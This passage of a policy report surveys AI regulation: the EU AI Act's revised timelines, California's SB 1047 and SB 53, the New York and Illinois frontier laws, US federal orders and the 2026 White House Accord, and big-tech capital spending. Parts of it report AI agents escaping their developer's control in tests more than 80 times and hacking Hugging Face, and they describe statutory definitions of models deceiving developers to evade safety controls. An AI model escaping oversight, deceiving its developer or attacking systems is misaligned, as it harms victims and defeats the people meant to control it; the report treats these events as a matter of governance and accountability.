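| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
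| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The EU AI Omnibus left the chapter on general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text shows no change to the four basic duties, the 10^25 threshold or the maximum fine. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the delay for high-risk AI applies only to a different chapter, and adds that the Omnibus gave the AI Office more power, including over some products that developers build on their own models.

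Legislators thus postponed the core of the 2021 proposal, which predated ChatGPT, and kept the rules they had added during the surge. The newer rules affect a few dozen companies, most of them foreign, and developers already had a code to follow. The high-risk rules affect hospitals, banks and manufacturers all over Europe, which had strong reasons to ask for more time. The postponement is therefore not evidence that the newer rules have deeper political support.

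### Did the Act change what developers do elsewhere?

EU rules often spread because a company finds it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. There is good reason to expect it with the AI Act, because a developer trains a frontier model once and sells it around the world. A dangerous ability that the developer finds and removes to satisfy the AI Office is therefore gone for American customers too.

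The companies' published safety documents give this only weak support. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework in September 2025, weeks after Google signed a code that lists manipulation as one of four risks to assess. The timing fits the claim, but the company had been studying manipulation for years. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks in April 2025. It signed the code a few months later, so it now has to assess that risk for the AI Office.

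The code also did not lead to many new frameworks. Most companies that have a framework published it before the code was final, and the Seoul deadline better explains those frameworks. Even Mistral, which is European and signed the code, lacked a full public framework in mid-2026. The Act also did not stop other companies from weakening their promises to pause.

Public documents may miss much of the effect, because the code lets developers send their full reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where these would help to reduce risk. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reports one sign of change that public documents would miss. Commission officials said in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the hacking incidents before the public knew. The companies might have done so anyway, as a courtesy to a regulator about to gain the power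 to fine them. But they had a legal duty to report serious incidents in Europe, and US federal law had no comparable requirement.

Later changes will be harder to attribute to the Act, since California and New York now ask for similar documents. The Act's most certain effect abroad is therefore modest. A public authority hears about some failures of American models sooner than it otherwise would.

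The chapter may also have done some harm outside Europe. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. CAISI's official duties include resisting foreign rules of this kind. The quarrel gave supporters of race policy another grievance, but there is no evidence that it made any company build faster.

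## Frontier transparency laws in US states

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which in some respects went further than the duties that the EU began imposing on model developers a year later. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill that February. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely (a "kill switch"). Outside auditors would have checked on the developer every year. The bill would also have made developers liable for "critical harms", which included cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024).

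OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Californian Democrats in Congress. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also feared that the bill would harm innovation. His first reason is hard to take at face value, because the law he signed a year later also applies only to the largest models. The new law differed mainly in how much it required of their developers.

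### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so the ten thousand chips that would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days would need more than nine months to reach California's. A frontier developer counts as "large", and takes on most of the duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

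Every large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the dangers of models it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days, with its reasons. The statute also requires the developer to follow its framework.

These frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. It must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both the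 scale of harm and one of these causes, although some summaries, including La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, list the casualties and the weapons as separate triggers.

A developer must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it releases the model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

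Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes which incidents count. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, but the statute limits this to deception that occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

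Large developers also send the office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so state officials may learn about a dangerous model that the public has never heard of.

The whistleblower clause bars a company from punishing employees whose work concerns these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Employees who are punished can sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the other duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large developers. The EU's fines, which rise with turnover, can be far larger.

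### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Its original penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment of March 2026 cut the penalties by 90% and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

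Illinois went further in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which follows the Californian model but requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The bill also sets rules for the auditor's access to the company and for publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

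California then regulated AI auditors with SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register, and bars auditors from checking their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" with a state credential. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires developers to buy an audit, though having one may reduce a developer's legal liability if its AI causes harm.

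| Law | Starts | Who has the main duties | Outside audit of developers | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Not required | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | January 2027 | Same | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027 | Same | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
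| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Registration compulsory from January 2029 under the statute | AI auditors | Voluntary | – |

The three laws for developers are similar enough that a company can write one framework for all of them. That keeps compliance costs down, but it also means New York's law adds less to California's than its original version would have.

### SB 53's first year

The frameworks published under SB 53 are hard to count because developers post them on their own websites and the law creates no public register. Most large American developers already had a framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. A company with both documents can break a promise in the voluntary one without necessarily breaching the legally required framework.

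The number of incident reports is also unknown. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. In early 2026, the office had not yet released its official reporting system and gave companies contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

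The first public allegation that a company had breached SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and as a precaution treated it as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul promises, said OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Under SB 53, failing to keep safety commitments that had been voluntary before 2026 could break the law, although no penalty followed in this case.

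The July attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents, was a much harder test of the statute. OpenAI's loss of control did not by itself make the attack an incident, because nobody was hurt. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception by a model, if the deception met the statute's other conditions. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of regulation want a lower threshold so that developers have to report attacks like this one.

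Another weakness is that the 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer can stay within the law if its monitoring is too poor to notice what its models do. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* repeats OpenAI's claim that it learned of its agents' attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

That complaint began California's first lawsuit over the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November. He based the case on laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, which are older and much broader than SB 53. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still matter to the case.

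California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, less than one maximum penalty under SB 53. A court could count many more violations, because the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public.

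OpenAI disputes this account. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that a company spokesman said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory had found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

Outsiders did learn something new from the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that its agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. IBTimes UK cautions that the count is OpenAI's own and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. However, Bonta could investigate companies long before SB 53, so the new law deserves little credit for the figure. He also says OpenAI is withholding information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson,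 2026) quotes his complaint that the subpoenas had yielded "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

Most of what the public knows about the summer's attacks came from the victims, the developers' announcements and the independent reports that OpenAI commissioned or allowed. So far, SB 53 has most clearly helped outsiders by letting them check a new model against a framework its developer must follow, as the Midas Project did. State officials may have learned much more from the confidential summaries, but the public cannot yet tell whether they did.

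### What attention contributed

California's laws on frontier models began well after the surge, and it is unusually clear who was behind them. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, co-sponsored SB 1047 through its political arm. The legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists Encode and the Secure AI Project, two groups that campaign on AI risk, among the official sponsors of SB 53. The laws' contents also fit with advocacy by such groups, since few legislators would write a clause about models escaping their developers' control unless somebody had persuaded them that this could happen.

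After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. In June 2025 they recommended "trust but verify", an approach that relied on companies' disclosures and outside checks on those disclosures. SB 53 adopted the disclosures but, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, left out the kill switch and third-party audits of earlier proposals. Newsom would probably not have convened the group if SB 1047 had never reached his desk, so the failed bill helped produce SB 53, though the new law was weaker.

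The votes show that legislators were not the main obstacle. Both houses had passed SB 1047, and SB 53 passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to PolicyRisk's *SB 53*. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, but that version dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing project. No senator voted against the bill on the floor until Wiener added the duties for developers. Illinois passed a stricter law by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), an article by the software vendor Airia. These margins suggest that legislators saw little political risk in regulating frontier developers.

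Polling explains less about why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 commissioned surveys that found large majorities for it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found more opponents than supporters. Voters who have never heard of a bill tend to answer according to how the pollster describes it. National worry about extinction from AI was near its low point at the time of the veto and somewhat higher when he signed SB 53, but a few percentage points in a national survey are unlikely to have changed his mind.

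Support from developers seems to have mattered more. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, days after its final major amendments. It would have preferred a federal law, but said AI development would not pause until Washington agreed on one. OpenAI still had concerns about SB 53, though both companies spoke favourably of the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. Culpepper's theory predicts that business loses influence when voters pay attention to an issue. In California, attention was enough to get a law passed, but the companies kept much of their influence over its contents. Wiener said in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that the missing audits might return under the next governor.

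On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend outside evaluators, a kill switch and wider incident reporting, much of which he had vetoed two years earlier. The attacks by AI agents and the alarm that followed are the obvious cause, though Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate who wants to contrast himself with Donald Trump. Illinois's legislature, by contrast, passed compulsory audits in May, and the governor signed them on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also date from early 2025, so the attacks may have helped their passage but did not inspire them.

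Attention to the stakes of AGI probably deserves about 80% of the credit for SB 53. That is a larger share than for the EU's systemic-risk duties, because California had no general AI bill under way that legislators could have added these rules to. The share may be as high for the Illinois audits, but it is lower for California's two auditor laws, which also cover the compliance of ordinary AI products.

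### A written promise and a legal duty

The large share matters less if the laws changed little, and critics can argue that SB 53 mostly required what leading developers already did. A dozen companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, before any state required one. Anthropic could support the law partly because complying would require few changes.

Before the law, a company that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment. If xAI now released a frontier model without a transparency report, as it released Grok 4 without a model card, it could face a penalty. The law also applies to sufficiently large companies that never made a promise, and it makes a promise harder to abandon quietly, because the company has to publish the change and defend it.

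This reply holds for companies that break their promises, but less so for companies that make weak ones. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and lower its standards, provided it explains why. The law may even reward vague drafting, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause can hardly be caught breaking its word. The Illinois auditors will face the same difficulty when a company's framework commits it to little.

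The experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 proposed to close this gap. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they recommended that the state write minimum standards and require independent testing during training as well as before release. Under their proposal, the state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours to report an incident, and that the state might assign auditors to companies so that auditors don't need to please their clients to get work. The experts would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

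None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Newsom has considered calling a special session before then, but Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported on 26 November that he was still waiting for legislative leaders to agree.

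## United States federal policy from the 2023 order to the 2026 accord

California, New York and Illinois wrote laws for frontier developers, but Congress passed none. Since 2023, federal policy on frontier models has consisted almost entirely of promises companies made at the White House and presidential orders. This makes it a fair test of what attention can achieve without legislation.

### The promises of July 2023

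In July 2023, less than two months after the extinction statement, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to make voluntary commitments. According to CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven*, the companies agreed to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, such as help with biological weapons. They also agreed to share what they learned about risks, guard the weights of unreleased models and reward people who reported flaws.

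Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple later brought the total to 16. The administration called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", according to FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, reporters asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the commitments. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some said they would, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

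The companies had done part of what they promised, with more progress on testing and cybersecurity than on telling the public what their models could do. It is unclear how much of this the promises caused. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 months before anyone signed.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on subjects from biological security to housing discrimination. For frontier models, it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the weights and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters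 had to report them too.

This was the first compulsory federal duty on frontier developers, but it gave the department no power to stop a release. It also didn't apply to any model then on sale. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had used about a fifth of the threshold. xAI's Grok 3 was probably the first released model that outsiders judged to be clearly above it, and it came out in February 2025, after the order had been revoked.

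Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) called the order "dangerous" and said it imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control". On 23 January, Trump told agencies to undo any work under Biden's order that conflicted with American leadership in AI. Agencies had already finished many of the order's tasks, which were one-off jobs with deadlines of under a year, so the revocation mainly ended ongoing duties.

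| Part of the order | Progress by January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models above 10^26 operations | A pilot survey in 2024; a permanent rule proposed that September but not finished | Lapsed |
| Testing of frontier models at NIST | Institute open, with agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Survived as CAISI |
| Safeguards for the government's own use of AI | Rules in force from 2024 | Looser rules from April 2025, which kept each agency's chief AI officer |

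Attention to the stakes of AGI probably deserves about 70% of the credit for the reporting duty, and the same share for the agenda at Bletchley that week. It deserves far less for the sections on discrimination and federal purchasing, which continued work officials had begun before ChatGPT.

The reporting duty was very short-lived in federal law, and its only lasting effect came through California's legislature, which adopted its threshold. Scott Wiener used the same figure in SB 1047, and SB 53 made it law.

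### Overriding the states

The next federal question was whether the states could keep such laws. Congress has the clearest power to pre-empt them, which means overriding state law with federal law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposed ten-year moratorium on state rules, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans had renewed the effort by November. An attempt to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed.

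Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The administration argued that America needed a single national framework to keep pace with China (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order is therefore a clear example of using the AI race to justify limiting governance. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

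He has been mostly right so far. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that by May several other parts of the plan had stalled, including the Commerce Department's review of state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and Illinois passed its stricter law the following year.

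In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI in decisions such as hiring, and xAI and the Justice Department later sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker version based on notices to the public. The lawsuits may have contributed, though Colorado's legislature had already postponed the law once in 2025, before Trump issued his order.

Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) pointed out in late November that none of the administration's attempts to override state AI laws since the order had been a statute. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's original one as overridden wherever they conflict with a federal scheme. Privacy campaigners say the commission lacks the power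 to do this.

Attention clearly helped the states in 2025, but attention to AGI may have had little to do with it. When David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the December order, he stressed that the administration would leave state laws on children's online safety alone. That promise makes sense only if those laws were a large part of what opponents wanted to protect.

### Congress after the elections of November 2026

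The most serious federal bill was a 269-page draft from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It borrowed California's revenue threshold, its reporting deadlines and most of its definition of catastrophic risk. It added outside audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, states would lose the power to regulate how developers build models. Both the audits and the limit on state power would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

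The draft's authors later split it into smaller bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July and still had not had a hearing two months later. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow."

The elections changed the bargaining. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Trahan has since begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

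He or other Republicans will matter because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach that number. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him. A strong federal law in 2027 is possible, but it probably requires Trump's consent or a much angrier Republican Party.

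### The return of voluntary review

The White House had meanwhile begun to reconsider some of the oversight it had revoked. During the alarm over Mythos in May 2026, officials considered requiring developers to get government clearance before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, was much weaker. It asked agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government their models. It expressly did not authorise "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*). An earlier draft would have asked companies to submit models up to 90 days before release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI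 Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the final order cut this to 30 days after industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow their products.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration had belatedly realized it needed to redo what it had "hastily dismantled". He had a point, but Trump's order only invited companies to report, whereas Biden's required it. After officials met the largest developers in August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the government was also keeping the terms of its rulebook from the public.

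### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents and 17 days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing. The six were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although both had signed the 2023 commitments.

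The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
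- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord fits on one page and contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the Accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing. Each company therefore picks its own auditor and largely decides what the auditor examines. None of the Accord's four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or to delay a model that fails.

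The third layer, an outside auditor with access to a company's systems, is a small governance gain, and the companies had made no joint promise of this kind in 2023 or at Seoul. It also resembles the outside evaluators in Amodei's essay, but none of the four layers includes his proposals on pacing or international cooperation. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". AP adds that the companies were already taking some of the steps.

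The Accord could still acquire some legal weight. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists several ways this could happen: regulators could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, customers could write the four layers into contracts, and a court might use them to decide what reasonable care looks like. The Accord also says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day. Voluntary frameworks did become law in California, but that required a legislature willing to enact them.

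### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced on 4 October that four officials would lead a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, and Scott Kupor, who runs federal personnel policy. The Force has no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Ferguson was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped their tests. He is the Force's most powerful member, but his powers come from the FTC and don't depend on the Force.

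The Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches and other failures. The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

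Its most concrete result came on 3 December, when members met the six signatories and agreed on dates for the Accord. CNA (2026) relays the White House's account:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

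If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before the Illinois law requires them. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. The companies that missed the Seoul deadline faced only criticism, as would any that miss these dates, unless Congress or a regulator steps in.

### A new name for the same technology

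On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order. For now, the new term covers whatever the law already called artificial intelligence, whereas writers on AI risk have long used "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people at almost everything. The legal definition, in U.S. Code's *Definitions*, includes any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for goals that people set, so a program that recommends films could qualify.

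The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. The order puts no duties on companies.

The order's preamble describes systems that already go beyond imitating human intelligence and offer "limitless opportunities", and it never mentions a risk. According to Hindustan Times, the new name was meant to improve the public's opinion of AI when 71% of people in a Quinnipiac poll wanted stricter guardrails. The order may therefore be mostly marketing, which makes it weak evidence of what the president believes about AGI. It still shows that an administration can adopt the vocabulary of people who fear superintelligence while rejecting limits on building it. Much as Karnofsky feared, the order puts the claim about AI's power into official usage and leaves out the claim about its danger.

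### What the second wave bought

The alarm of 2026 has so far done less for federal governance of AI than the alarm of 2023 did. The first wave led to a legal duty to report on the largest models and a testing institute that still exists, while the second has led to promises from six companies and a task force with no powers. This comparison somewhat overstates the first wave's effect, since Biden was sympathetic from the start and Trump had to reverse himself to ask for auditors at all. But however far Trump had to move, the Accord contains no rules that companies must obey.

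Credit for the Accord is also harder to assign. The meeting was partly about public anger over data centres, and the clause on hacking is a direct response to the break-ins. Attention to the stakes of AGI might deserve 40% of the credit, but that figure is little more than a guess.

The second wave may still achieve more through Congress. Biden's order lasted only until the next president took office, and a statute with compulsory audits would matter more than everything either wave got from the White House. The election result makes such a statute more likely, though NBC's question combined AI and data centres, and many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills. A law could also leave the country worse off if Congress overrides the state laws in exchange for federal duties that expire after three years.

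## Capital spending and computing projects

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft account for most of the spending that critics of the attention surge have in mind. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their combined capital expenditure passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They spent more in those three months than in the whole of 2022. They have told investors to expect a combined $720–740 billion for 2026. S&P Global (2026) reports that these four and Oracle accounted for 30% of all capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies in 2025, up from 13% in 2020.

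### Twelve years of spending

Charles Fitzgerald, who writes the blog Platformonomics, adds up the companies' spending every year, including equipment they obtain through finance leases. The table uses his *Follow the CAPEX* editions from 2021 to 2025 and his *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. His early totals leave out Meta, so the table adds the figures from Meta's results for 2019 and 2020.

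Voronoi, a data graphics site, puts the four companies' capital spending in 2015 at $23.8 billion, apparently without leases. Adding the $5.4 billion of property that Amazon acquired through leases in the year to March 2016 gives about $29 billion, which is more comparable with the later totals. The partial sums for 2016 and 2017 come from Alphabet's accounts, the cash-flow figures in Amazon (2017) and Amazon (2018), and Meta's 2017 results.

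| Year | Combined capital expenditure, $ billion | Growth trend of 2015–2022, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 29 (24 without leases) | 29 |
| 2016 | 17 (Alphabet and Amazon only) | – |
| 2017 | 30 (without Microsoft) | – |
| 2018 | – | – |
| 2019 | 89 | – |
| 2020 | 113 | – |
| 2021 | 143 | – |
| 2022 | 159 | 159 |
| 2023 | 155 | 203 |
| 2024 | 251 | 259 |
| 2025 | 416 | 330 |
| 2026 | 720–740 (guidance) | 420 |

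Other published totals differ by tens of billions of dollars, mostly because they treat leases differently. A company that signs a finance lease gets its servers or building now and pays over several years. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* puts Microsoft's 2025 capital spending at $83 billion, while Platformonomics, which counts leases, puts it at $118 billion. The research institute Epoch AI found that the companies also report capital spending differently. Microsoft includes newly leased assets and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta includes lease costs only as it repays the principal, and Alphabet reports only cash purchases. Amazon's 2026 guidance is also for cash, according to *Over $700 Billion for 2026*, so the combined guidance mixes slightly different measures.

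Some counts also subtract sales of property and equipment. Alphabet bought $10.2 billion of these assets in 2016 and sold $0.24 billion, so subtracting sales lowers its total by about 2%. Including Oracle makes a bigger difference. Voronoi's 2025 total is $448 billion for five companies, compared with $416 billion for four. The counts still show similar growth between 2022 and 2025, 2.8-fold in Voronoi's series and 2.6-fold in the table.

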